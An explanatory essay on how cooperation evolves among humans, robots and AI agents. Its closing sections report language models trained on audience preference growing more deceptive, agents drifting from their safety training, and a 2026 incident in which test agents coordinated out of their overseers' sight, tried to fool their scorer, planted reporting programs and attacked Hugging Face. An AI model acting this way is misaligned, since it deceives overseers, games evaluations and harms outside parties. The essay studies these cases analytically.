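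The most important difference for selection between groups is conformity, a disproportionate tendency to copy the majority. Suppose that 94% of one group and 6% of another hold a norm, and that a tenth of each group moves to the other every generation, which changes the shares to 85% and 15%. If each young person then copies one adult at random, copying leaves those shares unchanged, and repeated mixing brings them to about 55% and 45% after ten generations. If each young person instead copies the majority of three randomly chosen adults, the shares return to 94% and 6% every generation, so the groups never converge.

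Biologists measure such differences with F<sub>ST</sub>, the share of the variation in a trait that lies between groups. It is 0 if every group has the same mix and 1 if everyone in one group has the trait and nobody in the other does. In the example, F<sub>ST</sub> stays at 0.78 with conformity and falls to about 0.01 without it. The theory section's two groups, with 80% and 20% altruists, have an F<sub>ST</sub> of 0.36, the same as their relatedness.

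Conformity and punishment preserve harmful norms as well as useful ones. People can punish one another for helping an outsider as readily as for robbing a neighbour. Groups can therefore settle on different norms, each of which resists change from within. In cultural group selection, some of these norms spread because the groups that hold them survive, grow or attract imitators more than other groups do.

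Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, illustrate this competition with two norms about livestock. One forbids stealing from anybody who follows the same norm, and the other forbids only stealing from relatives. Herders under the second norm keep losing animals to one another, so over time their population should shrink, move away or take up the first norm. But one herder can't start the change alone, because adopting the first norm would break the local rules and leave him worse off.

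In the theoretical example, altruists lost ground to free riders inside every group. This needn't happen in groups that punish free riders, because punishment can make it in an individual's interest to follow the group's norm. Competition between groups then only has to favour some stable norms over others.

### How much groups differ

*Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality* (Bell, Richerson and McElreath, 2009) compared cultural and genetic differences between neighbouring countries, using World Values Survey answers to measure culture. F<sub>ST</sub>, the share of variation that lies between groups rather than within them, averaged about 0.08 for culture and 0.005 for genes. In large groups, F<sub>ST</sub> is roughly equal to relatedness. By Hamilton's rule, a norm that disadvantages its followers could therefore spread by group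 selection if the benefit to other members were at least 12 or 13 times the followers' loss, whereas a gene with the same effect would need a benefit 200 times the loss.

Genetic differences can be even smaller. Handley and Mathew cite a study of 27 adjacent ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in which the largest genetic F<sub>ST</sub> was 0.002.

These figures show that selection between groups has more variation to act on in culture than in genes, but not that such selection has shaped culture. Most of the survey's questions have little to do with whether a country prospers, and people in different places may behave differently without having inherited different norms. *Educational attainment is associated with unconditional helping behaviour* raises this possibility for city suburbs, where differences in helping could reflect how individuals adapt to local hardship.

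### How fast one culture replaces another

*Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (Soltis, Boyd and Richerson, 1995) estimates how often groups disappear, using ethnographers' records from New Guinea, where small groups often fought one another. Roughly 2% to 31% of groups disappeared per generation, depending on the region, often because a defeated group scattered and its members joined others. It concludes that a single beneficial trait would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread through this process.

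A rough calculation gives similar numbers. Suppose 10% of the groups without a useful norm break up in each generation, groups with the norm never do, and the surviving groups divide to fill the gaps. The norm then takes about 42 generations, or about 1,000 years, to spread from 10% of the groups to 90%. If 20% of the groups without the norm break up in each generation, it takes about 500 years. This is fast compared with genetic evolution, but too slow to explain a change in customs that took a century.

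Groups can also replace one another without any of them breaking up. *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* lists two ways this can happen: some groups grow faster than others, and some have neighbours who copy them more. Copying can be much quicker than extinction, but the neighbours have to see which group is doing well and guess which of its customs is responsible, so they may copy the wrong one.

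### Whom Kenyan herders help

If competition between groups shaped the norms of cooperation, people should cooperate most with those who share their culture. Handley and Mathew tested this in northern Kenya among the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, four ethnic groups of herders who compete for pasture and water and often raid one another's cattle. They asked 759 people from nine clans whether they agreed with 49 statements about how people should behave. From the answers they calculated F<sub>ST</sub>, the share of variation that lies between groups, for each pair of groups. It was at most 0.058 for clans of the same ethnic group and for territorial sections of the Turkana, and ranged from 0.087 to 0.215 for different ethnic groups.

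Nearly all participants also judged 16 short stories in which somebody could help or harm a stranger, such as by sharing a well or stealing livestock. The stranger belonged to the same clan, another clan or another ethnic group. The more the stranger's culture differed from their own, the less often participants endorsed cooperation. A rise in F<sub>ST</sub> from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted chance of endorsement. Participants gave the least support to trusting a stranger to sell one's cow in town and bring back the money, and the most to sharing relief food with a hungry woman and helping an injured man to hospital.

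The association is strong, but its cause is less clear. Cultural difference and geographical distance were so closely correlated in this sample (0.93) that their effects are hard to separate. Handley and Mathew reply that differences in norms about raiding predicted cooperation best, and that these were less closely correlated with distance (0.63). The study covers only four ethnic groups, and it measured what people said was right rather than what they did. Also, anything that makes people favor their own group would produce much the same pattern, whether or not past competition between groups had shaped their norms.

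One exception suggests that groups can set norms deliberately. The Rendille endorsed cooperation with the Samburu more often than with other Rendille clans, although the Samburu differ from them more than those clans do. The Rendille are fewer and militarily weaker than the Samburu and depend on their friendship.

### Punishment, firms and rival groups

In an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), 84 participants chose between two groups with different rules in each of 30 rounds. Members of both groups could pay tokens into a common fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. In a group of ten, a member got back only 0.16 of each token they paid in, though the group as a whole gained 0.6. In one of the groups, members could also spend tokens to reward or fine each other. Only about a third of participants joined that group at first. By the end, more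 than nine tenths had joined it and were paying in nearly everything they had, while contributions in the other group had fallen to almost nothing.

Here the better rules spread because people moved to the group that had them, which took an afternoon instead of centuries. Fining has its own free-rider problem. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* explains that punishment is altruistic when the punisher pays for it and others benefit, so everyone may prefer to leave it to someone else. But the cost of fining falls as free riders become rare, because there are fewer people to fine.

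Handley and Mathew regard a study of firms by Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018) as the most direct support for cultural group selection so far. People in the study trusted others more if they worked in industries with more competition between firms. Trust also rose among people who moved to more competitive industries, and in American states where competition had increased. The last two results make it less likely that trusting people had simply chosen competitive industries. However, a worker who becomes more trusting soon after changing jobs has probably adapted to a new workplace, whereas in the theory, firms with uncooperative cultures fail and others take their place. Reporting trust in a survey also demands less of people than cooperating at work.

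The same study found more trust among laboratory participants whose groups faced stronger competition. Other experiments have found that competition has large effects on cooperation itself. In *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, the groups changed every round, but competition between them still greatly increased contributions to a common fund. It also raised average earnings. Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016), in *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, removed the lowest-earning groups from the game, and contributions became very high.

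Group competition can have this effect because it can make contributing profitable for the individual. Suppose that contributing costs a member 1 and brings back 0.4. If it also raises the group's chance of winning a prize worth 3 to each member by 25 percentage points, the contributor can expect to get back 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.15, so even a selfish member will contribute. These participants were responding to an incentive, so the experiments are good evidence that people cooperate when their group is under threat. They are weaker evidence about evolution, because no participant inherited a norm from the members of a surviving group.

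### Repeated meetings and group competition together

Another theory is that kindness to strangers is left over from a time when people lived in small groups and would meet nearly everyone again. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) simulated repeated meetings and group competition, first separately and then together, in populations of 40 groups of 24 members. They tried 936 combinations of assumptions and ran each 50 times.

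Their players meet in pairs and take turns. Each has an endowment of 1 and can send any part of it to the other, who receives double that amount. If both always send everything, each ends every round with 2 instead of 1.

With repeated meetings alone, players who answer every transfer with a larger one often spread at first, but then cooperation collapses. The collapse starts with a strategy that Efferson and colleagues call ambiguous reciprocity, which answers small transfers with larger ones and large transfers with smaller ones. Suppose an ambiguous player sends 0.3 plus 0.4 times whatever it last received. Two cooperative partners respond to it differently:

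| | Strict partner | Lenient partner |
|---|---|---|
| Partner sends | 0.2 + 0.8 × last transfer | 0.8 + 0.2 × last transfer |
| Transfers settle at (ambiguous player, partner) | 0.56 and 0.65 | 0.67 and 0.93 |
| Ambiguous player earns per round | 1.74 | 2.20 |
| Cooperative partners earn with each other | 2 | 2 |

Ambiguous players do worse than strict cooperators but better than lenient ones. Strict and lenient cooperators all send everything when they play each other, so selection can't keep the population strict. Chance eventually makes it lenient enough for ambiguous players to invade. Players who always send back less than they received then replace the ambiguous ones.

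Group competition alone supported cooperation only when migration was fairly low, the richer group won very reliably, and groups competed before their members moved away and took the gains from cooperation with them. When Efferson and colleagues combined the two mechanisms, cooperation within groups evolved under a much wider range of conditions, often at levels far above the sum of what each mechanism had produced alone. The groups didn't have to differ much. Only about 4–7% of the variation in strategies was between groups, less than Handley and Mathew found for norms between the Kenyan ethnic groups.

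In the combined model, players evolved to return more than they had received to members of their own group and less to outsiders. Efferson and colleagues then had about 70 pairs of people from two groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka, play a single round of a similar game. Each player started with roughly half of a good day's wage, a considerable stake. The odds that a first player would send more were 6.3 times as high with a partner from the same group, and the odds that the second player would return more were 4.7 times as high. As the combined model predicts, second players tended to return more than the first player had sent if they were from the same group, and less if they were not.

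This fits the theory well, but the experiment can't distinguish an evolved disposition from a norm the players learned as children. The finding that repeated meetings alone always fail also depends on the model. In Stewart and Plotkin's simulations, where players could only cooperate or defect, generous strategies persisted.

### Hostility to outsiders

The Ngenika and the Perepka gave less to outsiders, but neither group remembered any fighting with the other. Elsewhere, cooperation within groups comes with violence between them. In one Turkana area, cattle raids cause 20% of male deaths and half of the deaths of adult men. According to Handley and Mathew, Turkana norms encourage raids on other ethnic groups and discourage raids on nearly a million fellow Turkana. A raid takes a great deal of cooperation among the raiders, but it is selfish towards the herders, who lose their animals and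 sometimes their lives.

Choi and Bowles (2007) argued that altruism towards one's own group and hostility towards outsiders may have evolved together. In their simulations of early human groups, neither trait could evolve by itself, but the two could evolve together because hostile groups started wars and groups with many altruists tended to win them. If this is right, competition between groups has made people less selfish towards members of their own group and more hostile to outsiders.

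But cooperation within a group doesn't require conflict with another group. Böhm and Rockenbach (2013), in *The Inter-Group Comparison – Intra-Group Cooperation Hypothesis*, note that such conflict raises cooperation within groups but leaves everyone collectively worse off. In their experiment, participants cooperated more when they merely saw how another, independent group was doing, and this didn't require anyone to lose. Baldassarri and Grossman (2013), in *The Effect of Group Attachment and Social Position on Prosocial Behavior*, studied 2,597 members of farmers' organisations in Uganda and found that attachment to a group made people more generous, beyond the effect of living close together.

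Cultural differences don't always produce hostility. *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia* reports that neighbouring groups of bonobos can prefer different prey and still tolerate one another. Among the Kenyan herders, the Borana were the most willing to help other ethnic groups, and Handley and Mathew connect this with the influence of Islam. A religion can join people from several ethnic groups into one larger group, though that group also has outsiders.

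### The case for individual benefit

West, El Mouden and Gardner (2011), in *Sixteen common misconceptions about the evolution of cooperation in humans*, argue that individual benefit explains much of human cooperation more simply than selection between groups does. If a group fines free riders, or if helpers gain allies and a good reputation, cooperating raises the helper's own success, so the benefit is mutual and selection between groups isn't needed to sustain it. They also argue that giving money away in a laboratory game doesn't show that people are altruistic, since they may be following habits that benefit them over a lifetime.

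Much of the evidence for cultural group selection fits this view. Turkana warriors who show cowardice on a raid risk a beating and a fine from their age mates, so joining in may be safer. Gürerk's participants moved to the group that punished free riders because its members came to earn more. *Prosociality predicts labor market success around the world* (Kosse and Tincani, 2020) found that more prosocial people did better at work, using data on about 80,000 people in 76 countries. This is a correlation, and success might make people generous instead of the reverse, but one would expect the opposite correlation if generosity usually held people back.

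Supporters of cultural group selection can accept all this. Handley and Mathew explicitly take enforcement for granted and ask why groups enforce the norms they do, since punishment could uphold almost any norm. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* suggests a simpler answer, that people evaluate norms and shape them to suit their own interests. The Rendille's friendship with the Samburu looks like an example of this.

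Handley and Mathew consider raiding a counterexample. Herders know how the raids harm them, and elders periodically try to make peace, yet the norms still encourage raids. If people simply chose the norms that suited them, they would presumably have dropped these. But a norm that is bad for most people can still suit some. Glowacki and Wrangham found that among the Nyangatom, herders in nearby Ethiopia, older men who had often gone raiding in their youth had more wives and children.

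The two sides therefore disagree mostly about where norms come from. Surveys taken at one time can't settle this; researchers would need to follow many groups and their norms over generations. The two sides largely agree that cooperation lasts where people who break the norm end up worse off for it.

### Competition between individuals

Competition between groups rewards cooperation within them. But people also compete with members of their own group for jobs, bonuses and customers, which might make them less moral. To test this, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, had 45 research teams each design an online experiment, then randomly assigned 18,123 participants to the designs. In one, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved, and those in the competitive condition got a bonus if they claimed more than a rival. In another, whoever did best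 out of 25 people on a dull task won £10, and participants then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity.

Competition made behaviour slightly worse, by an average of 0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). In a random pair with one participant from each condition, the one who had competed would have behaved worse about 52% of the time. The effect fell to 0.066 after an adjustment for four designs in which more people had dropped out of one condition than the other. There was no clear effect in the half of the designs that the teams rated higher for quality.

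Results also varied between designs more than chance would explain, and the true effect had a standard deviation of about 0.17 across designs. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten, however many people took part. Any single experiment, including the well-known ones that Huber and colleagues set out to check, is therefore a poor guide to how competition affects morals.

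These experiments measure how people react to a few minutes of competition with strangers, and they don't include selection. If people who cheat win promotions year after year and train their successors, an organisation can become dishonest even though competition hardly changes how any individual behaves.

### How careless research spreads

In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) describe how selection acts on scientists' research methods. Universities hire and promote researchers partly by the number of papers they publish. Laboratories whose methods yield more papers place more of their students in jobs, and the students take the methods with them. Careless methods that yield more papers can therefore spread even if nobody notices the incentive and, as the model assumes, every researcher has complete integrity.

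Each of the model's 100 laboratories puts a certain effort, e, into avoiding mistakes, on a scale from 1 to 100. More effort makes studies slower. In each period, a laboratory starts a new study with probability

h = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀ e

Effort also reduces false positives, which are studies that find an effect where there is none. If W is the probability of detecting an effect that does exist, the false-positive rate is

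α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

One hypothesis in ten is true, and journals publish new positive results but not new negative ones. With W at 0.8, the formulas give these results for 100 periods:

| Effort | Studies started | False-positive rate | True findings published | False findings published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62 | 5% | 5 | 3 |
| 15 | 76 | 20% | 6 | 14 |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 8 | 60 |

The most careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as many papers as the most careful one. It even publishes a few more true findings, because it runs more studies, but 88% of its findings are false and readers can't tell which.

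In the simulations, all the laboratories began with an effort of 75. After every period, one laboratory closed, and the most successful of ten drawn at random founded a new one, which inherited the founder's effort with an occasional small change. Effort fell and the share of false findings rose.

Careless laboratories publish more findings that fail when others repeat the study, but replication only slowed the decline in effort in Smaldino and McElreath's model. Effort still ended up near the bottom when half of all studies were replications and each failure took away 100 times as much credit as a new finding added. Careful laboratories could then do better on average, but the most successful laboratories, which are the ones that found new laboratories, were careless ones that nobody had caught. Suppose that five of the ten laboratories in a draw are careless and that each has a one-in-five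 chance of escaping a failed replication. At least one will escape about two times in three, and it will usually have the longest list of papers.

In a 2023 correction, Smaldino and McElreath reported a coding error in one version of the model, in which laboratories could also evolve to do more replications. The error kept a laboratory's own replication rate from affecting its success. They say their conclusions hold after the correction. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* describes an attempt to rebuild the model without the original authors' involvement.

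The model shows that this process could happen, and the evidence that it has happened is suggestive. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the probability that a study detects a real effect, in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011. Power to detect small effects averaged 24% and didn't rise over those five decades, despite calls for larger studies. Pressure to publish also seems to have grown. Evolutionary biologists newly hired by the French research agency CNRS had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility of the biomedical scientific process as a whole* describes another model, by Higginson and Munafò, in which research groups do best by running small studies with a power of 10–40%.

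But low power could also persist because researchers misunderstand statistics or knowingly cut corners. To show that selection is responsible, researchers would have to find that laboratories with weaker methods produce more successors. The model also treats publications as the only route to success, whereas Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that the quality of a scientist's work and the esteem of colleagues matter too. They also acknowledge that there is still plenty of good science.

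A careless method is a selfish trait, because it helps a laboratory multiply at the expense of more careful ones. Punishment and reciprocity are less help here than in the cases above, because careful work produces knowledge that benefits everyone and doesn't help careful laboratories multiply. People who select laboratories by how much they publish get careless ones, just as egg farmers who bred from the birds that laid most got aggressive ones. But they can change what they select for. If journals published negative results on equal terms with positive ones, the most careless laboratory in the table would publish 1.6 times as much as the most careful one, instead of almost nine times as much. Some advantage would remain because careless studies are quicker. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* therefore also considers allocating funding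 partly by chance, so that a long list of papers matters less.

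## Experiments on evolved robots, digital organisms and language-model agents

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, a laboratory inherits little more than a number representing how hard it tries to avoid mistakes. Researchers have also run competitions between artificial agents with much richer behaviour, from simulated robots to large language models, which learn to produce text by training on human writing. These agents resemble the systems in Hendrycks's prediction more closely than hens or herders do.

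An artificial agent may act selfishly because selection favoured doing so. A language model may also act selfishly because people do so in the text it learned from, or because the instructions it receives (its prompt) are to score as many points as it can. Only selfishness that spread by selection is evidence about what selection favours, so each experiment has to be judged by what its agents inherit and whether that changed.

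### Robots that can share food

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, evolved simulated robots that search an arena in groups of eight for food items and push them to a white wall. A robot that delivers an item can keep a reward, c, or give it up so that the other seven split a reward, b. A small neural network uses the robot's sensor readings to control its wheels and whether it shares. The robot's 33 genes set the strengths of the network's 33 connections.

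The genes started at random values, so the first robots wandered aimlessly and shared about half of the few items they delivered. Each robot's chance of passing on its genes was proportional to its points. The experiment ran for 500 generations, with 200 groups in each.

Waibel and colleagues set the relatedness in each group by cloning. One kind of group contained six copies of one robot and one copy each of two others. Two robots picked at random from such a group are clones in 30 cases out of 56, which gives a relatedness of about 0.54. If a kept item is worth 1 and a shared one 4, a robot that shares gives up 1, and on average 2.1 of the 4 goes to its clones. Sharing should therefore spread in these groups and disappear in groups of unrelated robots.

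The researchers combined five levels of relatedness (r) with five ratios of c to b, and evolved 20 separate populations for each of the 25 combinations. Sharing became common whenever r was greater than c/b and rare whenever r was smaller, as Hamilton's rule predicts. When r equaled c/b, sharing stayed close to half on average, but it varied more than ten times as much between populations as in the other treatments, because selection favored neither more nor less sharing and chance determined the outcome.

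The rule's original derivation assumes that mutations have small effects on fitness. The rule still predicted the outcome here, even though more than 40% of the mutations tested changed a robot's foraging performance by over a quarter. In other ways, the conditions suited the rule, because rewards were additive and each group competed with the whole population. This prevented the local competition that cancels the benefit of helping in Taylor's model.

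Selection clearly produced this result, because the robots had no training text or instructions and started with random genes. The experiment confirms where the threshold lies, but it doesn't show how often real agents are above it, because the researchers chose the rewards and the number of clones.

A similar experiment shows that mutually beneficial cooperation can become altruistic when agents have a selfish alternative. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes groups of ten robots that could push small tokens alone or large tokens together. A small token earned a point for the robot that pushed it, and a large one earned a point for everyone in the group. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, robots evolved to push large tokens together when there were only large tokens. When there were small tokens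 too, unrelated robots pushed those instead, while related robots still pushed the large ones even though this lowered their own scores.

Unrelated robots may even evolve to avoid helping. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, simulated robots without memory worked in pairs. Those that always worked with a clone evolved to help often. Those with unrelated partners evolved to forage well, and they helped less often than they would have by accident if they couldn't see their partners. Collisions harm the robots, so they may partly just be avoiding other robots.

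### Robots that hide information

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) gave each competing robot a blue light that the others could see. The robots soon evolved to find food, but at first they switched their lights on and off at random. Since successful robots gathered around the food, the light was brightest there and led rivals to it. Selection then favoured robots that gave off less light near food.

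The robots never stopped signalling completely. As the light became a poorer guide to food, hiding it made less difference to a robot's score, so selection for hiding it weakened. The populations settled at a level where the light gave little information about food, with a good deal of variation between robots.

Like the lancet liver fluke, these robots were selfish in their effects but had no motive. *After 150 years of watching* notes that deceptive strategies also emerged in another experiment, which varied the relatedness of communicating robots. An agent can therefore mislead others without having a sophisticated mind. If a developer found an AI system concealing information from competitors or from its users, that alone wouldn't show that the system wanted to deceive them.

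### Digital organisms that help their own copies

Digital organisms are small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. In *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting* (2011), Clune, Goldsby and colleagues used them to study which organisms altruists evolve to help. Some altruists helped close kin, some helped any organism with a very similar genome, and some helped organisms in which they could directly detect the gene for altruism. Selection always favoured the most accurate method available.

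An organism that carries the gene for altruism may still give very little, so recognising other carriers isn't always enough for altruism to increase. When all altruists had the same marker, however much they gave, the level of altruism didn't rise. It rose stably only when mutations that changed how much an organism gave also changed its marker, so that generous organisms could recognise one another.

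*Suicidal selection* reports simulations in which single-celled digital organisms evolved to kill themselves for the benefit of nearby kin, the most extreme kind of help. Kin selection alone was enough to produce this behavior. If the simulation's definition of kin included organisms with many genetic differences, free riders without the suicide gene could benefit. If the definition was too narrow, a new mutant with the gene didn't count as kin and failed to spread.

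In both studies, selection produced self-sacrifice, but the sacrifice favored copies of the gene responsible. An organism that dies for its kin may do nothing for others that don't share the gene.

### Language models in tournaments

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in tournaments of the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs Axelrod used. The main tournaments began with two copies each of ten classic strategies, such as tit for tat, and of two language models, one from Google and one from OpenAI.

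The match had a fixed probability of ending after each round. The prompt included this probability, the payoffs, the history of the match and the goal of maximising the total score. With a 10% chance of ending, a player who always cooperates against tit for tat can expect about 29 points in a match, and one who always defects can expect about 14. With a 75% chance, the cooperator can expect 4 points and the defector 5.3, because the defector gets 5 points in the first round and the match usually ends before tit for tat can retaliate.

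A tournament had five phases. After each phase, Payne and Alloui-Cros multiplied the number of copies of each strategy by the square of its score relative to the average. A strategy that scored 20% above average would therefore gain 44% more copies before rounding. The newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, had these results:

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini's cooperation rate | Gemini copies, first → last phase | GPT's cooperation rate | GPT copies, first → last phase |
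|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 2 → 2 | 88% | 2 → 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 2 → 2 | 87% | 2 → 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 2 → 16 | 96% | 2 → 0 |

In the tournament with the 75% chance, every consistently cooperative strategy died out. Only Gemini and a version of tit for tat that opens by defecting remained in the last phase. As in the one-shot dilemma, both would have defected on nearly every move, against each other and against copies of themselves, earning about 1 point a round instead of the 3 they would have earned by cooperating.

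With the 25% chance, the number of copies of each strategy never changed. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this an equilibrium "sweet spot", but rounding may explain much of it. A strategy with two copies gains a third only if it scores about 12% above average, and loses one only if it scores about 13% below. Smaller differences had no effect, though they could add up over many generations in a large population.

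Selection changed how many copies of each model there were, but not how any copy played, so Gemini didn't evolve to defect. In the 75% tournament, Gemini defected on almost every move, while GPT-4o mini cooperated. The prompt can't explain this difference, because it gave both models the same chance of the match ending and the same aim of scoring points. The difference must come from how the companies built and trained the models, though the experiment can't show which part of the training mattered.

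The models also wrote a short reason for each move. In a sample from the 75% tournament, 99% of Gemini's reasons mentioned the length of the match, compared with only 3 out of 10 of the GPT model's. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that this reasoning guided the moves. The pattern fits that view, but a model can also write a reason to justify a move it chose on other grounds.

Another tournament included these two models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and two other players, one that estimates its opponent's strategy and one that moves at random. Each round had a 10% chance of being the last. All three language models cooperated on more than 92% of their moves. Claude was the most forgiving, cooperating 63% of the time after a partner had exploited it, compared with 9% for Gemini. It still grew from four copies to five, while Gemini grew from four to six. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament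 only once and used small models that are now old, so the results don't show how the companies' current models would play.

### Strategies passed down in words

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) let strategies change over generations. Agents took turns as donors, and the recipient received twice what the donor gave up. Donors had some information about how recipients had treated others. At the end of each generation, the agents with the most resources survived, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

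Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous over the generations and did best, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. When agents could spend resources to punish others, Claude's populations did even better, but the other two models' populations did not benefit. Claude's results also varied considerably between runs.

These agents meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, since their strategies vary, pass from one generation to the next and affect survival. The survival rule was the same for all three models, but generosity rose in only one. The outcome of selection therefore depended on the strategies each model tended to write, which came from its training. An experiment with only one of the models could have made either generosity or selfishness look like the natural outcome.

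*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) reviews several more recent experiments, which give similarly mixed results. In a simulated world with scarce resources, Claude models mostly shared, whereas GPT-4o attacked other agents in 83% of trials and the Gemini 2.5 models did so in 50%. *CoopEval*, a 2026 study, found that current leading models defect unless they have a mechanism such as binding contracts. These experiments tested how models respond to a situation, not how selection changes them over generations.

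### Survival pressure and mate choice

*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) compared two kinds of competition in a simulated world of 16 agents, all controlled by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the survival version, agents gathered food, traded and fought, and died if their food ran out. In the mating version, half of the agents could propose to reproduce and the other half could accept or refuse.

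| | Survival version | Mating version |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 76 | 0 |
| Trades | 11 | 6 |
| Agents alive at the end | 3 of 16 | 12 of 19 |
| Turns | 60 | 40 |

Pasichnyk concludes that competition for mates eliminates aggression, apparently because agents avoid attacking a potential mate. That is possible, but the two versions also differed in world size, game length and available actions, and the mating version ran only once. Agents needed equally little to stay alive in both versions, so harsher conditions can't explain the attacks in the survival version.

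The other survival runs don't suggest that hardship increases aggression either. Attacks fell from 76 at the lowest cost of living to 19 at the highest, mostly because agents died sooner. Attacks made up about an eighth of all actions at the lowest cost and a tenth at the highest. Agents traded most, 29 times, at an intermediate cost, but this was also a single run.

Little selection took place in either version. Offspring in the mating version inherited traits such as strength and speed from their parents, but one unchanged language model made every agent's decisions, and no strategy passed from one game to the next. The attacks show how Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded to a description of a dangerous world. The model may have been following the many stories people have written about such worlds.

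### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, come closest to Hendrycks's scenario because they changed the models themselves. They had two small language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for audiences simulated by language models. They then trained the two models on the versions the audiences preferred. Repeating this process amounts to selection on outputs, and each round changes what the models write next.

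| Setting | Gain in success | Change in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The models became more deceptive even though their prompts included instructions to remain truthful. Their original training must have given them the ability to exaggerate, but the later training on winning messages made them do it more. This experiment is the clearest evidence from language models that competition can produce traits that harm people.

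El and Zou's experiment resembles the breeding of hens for egg production, which also made the birds more aggressive. El and Zou scored messages by whether the audience preferred them, and dishonesty rose along with the score. Their totals don't show how much of the gain came from dishonesty. A livelier pitch may win more customers and also happen to contain more false claims. If so, a developer could penalise the false claims and keep most of the gain.

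The percentages are also increases over earlier rates, so the 188.6% could be a large change in something that was initially rare. The simulated customers only read pitches. They never received a disappointing product, complained or bought from somebody else the next time, so dishonest sellers faced something like a one-shot dilemma. Real customers often discover a product's faults, as Internet Explorer users did when pages broke in it. Competition should favour deception most where people can't check a claim, or where they learn of a mistake too late to respond.

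*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes two ways in which agents that keep adapting after release can drift from the rules they learned in training. An agent may try breaking a rule, get a higher reward and then break it more often. Agents in a group may also copy others whose violations succeeded. In experiments with two small models, both processes quickly eroded the effects of earlier safety training, and current training methods gave only fragile protection.

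An agent that learns from its own rewards can drift in this way without rivals. When agents copy one another, violations spread by selection, as norms do among people. In both cases, though, the researchers had built a setting that rewarded violations. If breaking the rules reliably lost an agent its reward, the same learning process would make it more obedient.

### Agents that gave up their own task

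Some striking behaviour comes from groups of agents that nobody was selecting. In the AI Village, a public experiment by the nonprofit Sage, models from several companies work on tasks together. Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?* reports that they sometimes collaborated when they should have competed, and sometimes hacked a monitoring system to mark a task as done. Sage adds new models when companies launch them and retires some old ones, so neither habit has to help a model stay in the village.

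A much larger group formed by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software. Each agent had its own task and was supposed to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, and together they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

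An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so it could never see how the scorer handled that answer. One agent proposed leaving behind a small program that would report to the others when the scorer arrived. An agent that did this would gain nothing, and a fault in the program might make the agent fail its task. Several agents tried it anyway, and one noted that it wouldn't see the report and that leaving the program "would be altruistic".

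Other agents took larger risks. One agreed to a test that might crash its system beyond repair, announced it to the group and never reported back. Another had most of its budget left and hesitated to end its run for an experiment. The other agents urged it on, and it finally wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

A third agent promised to try a risky experiment, then stalled for two hours while another agent pressed it to keep its word. In its reasoning before it agreed, the third agent mentioned fairness and the value of the result to the others. Henry (2026) says in the blog post *Sacrifice Rational* that it went ahead, but Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm this.

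The agents often thought they had little to lose by making these sacrifices. Many had already seen the answer by cheating, and believed the scorer would therefore fail them whatever they did. Suppose such an agent thinks it has a 5% chance of passing, and that giving up this chance to run an experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. By its estimate, the group would lose 0.05 expected passes and gain 3. OpenAI had not built the check these agents expected, so some may have given up a good chance of passing.

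Agents didn't always put the group first, either. The agent that first proposed leaving a program behind deleted its own shortly before submitting, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. And most of the cooperation served a goal the agents shared. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack. The systems identified an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and a wish to help the others or return a favour in 21.

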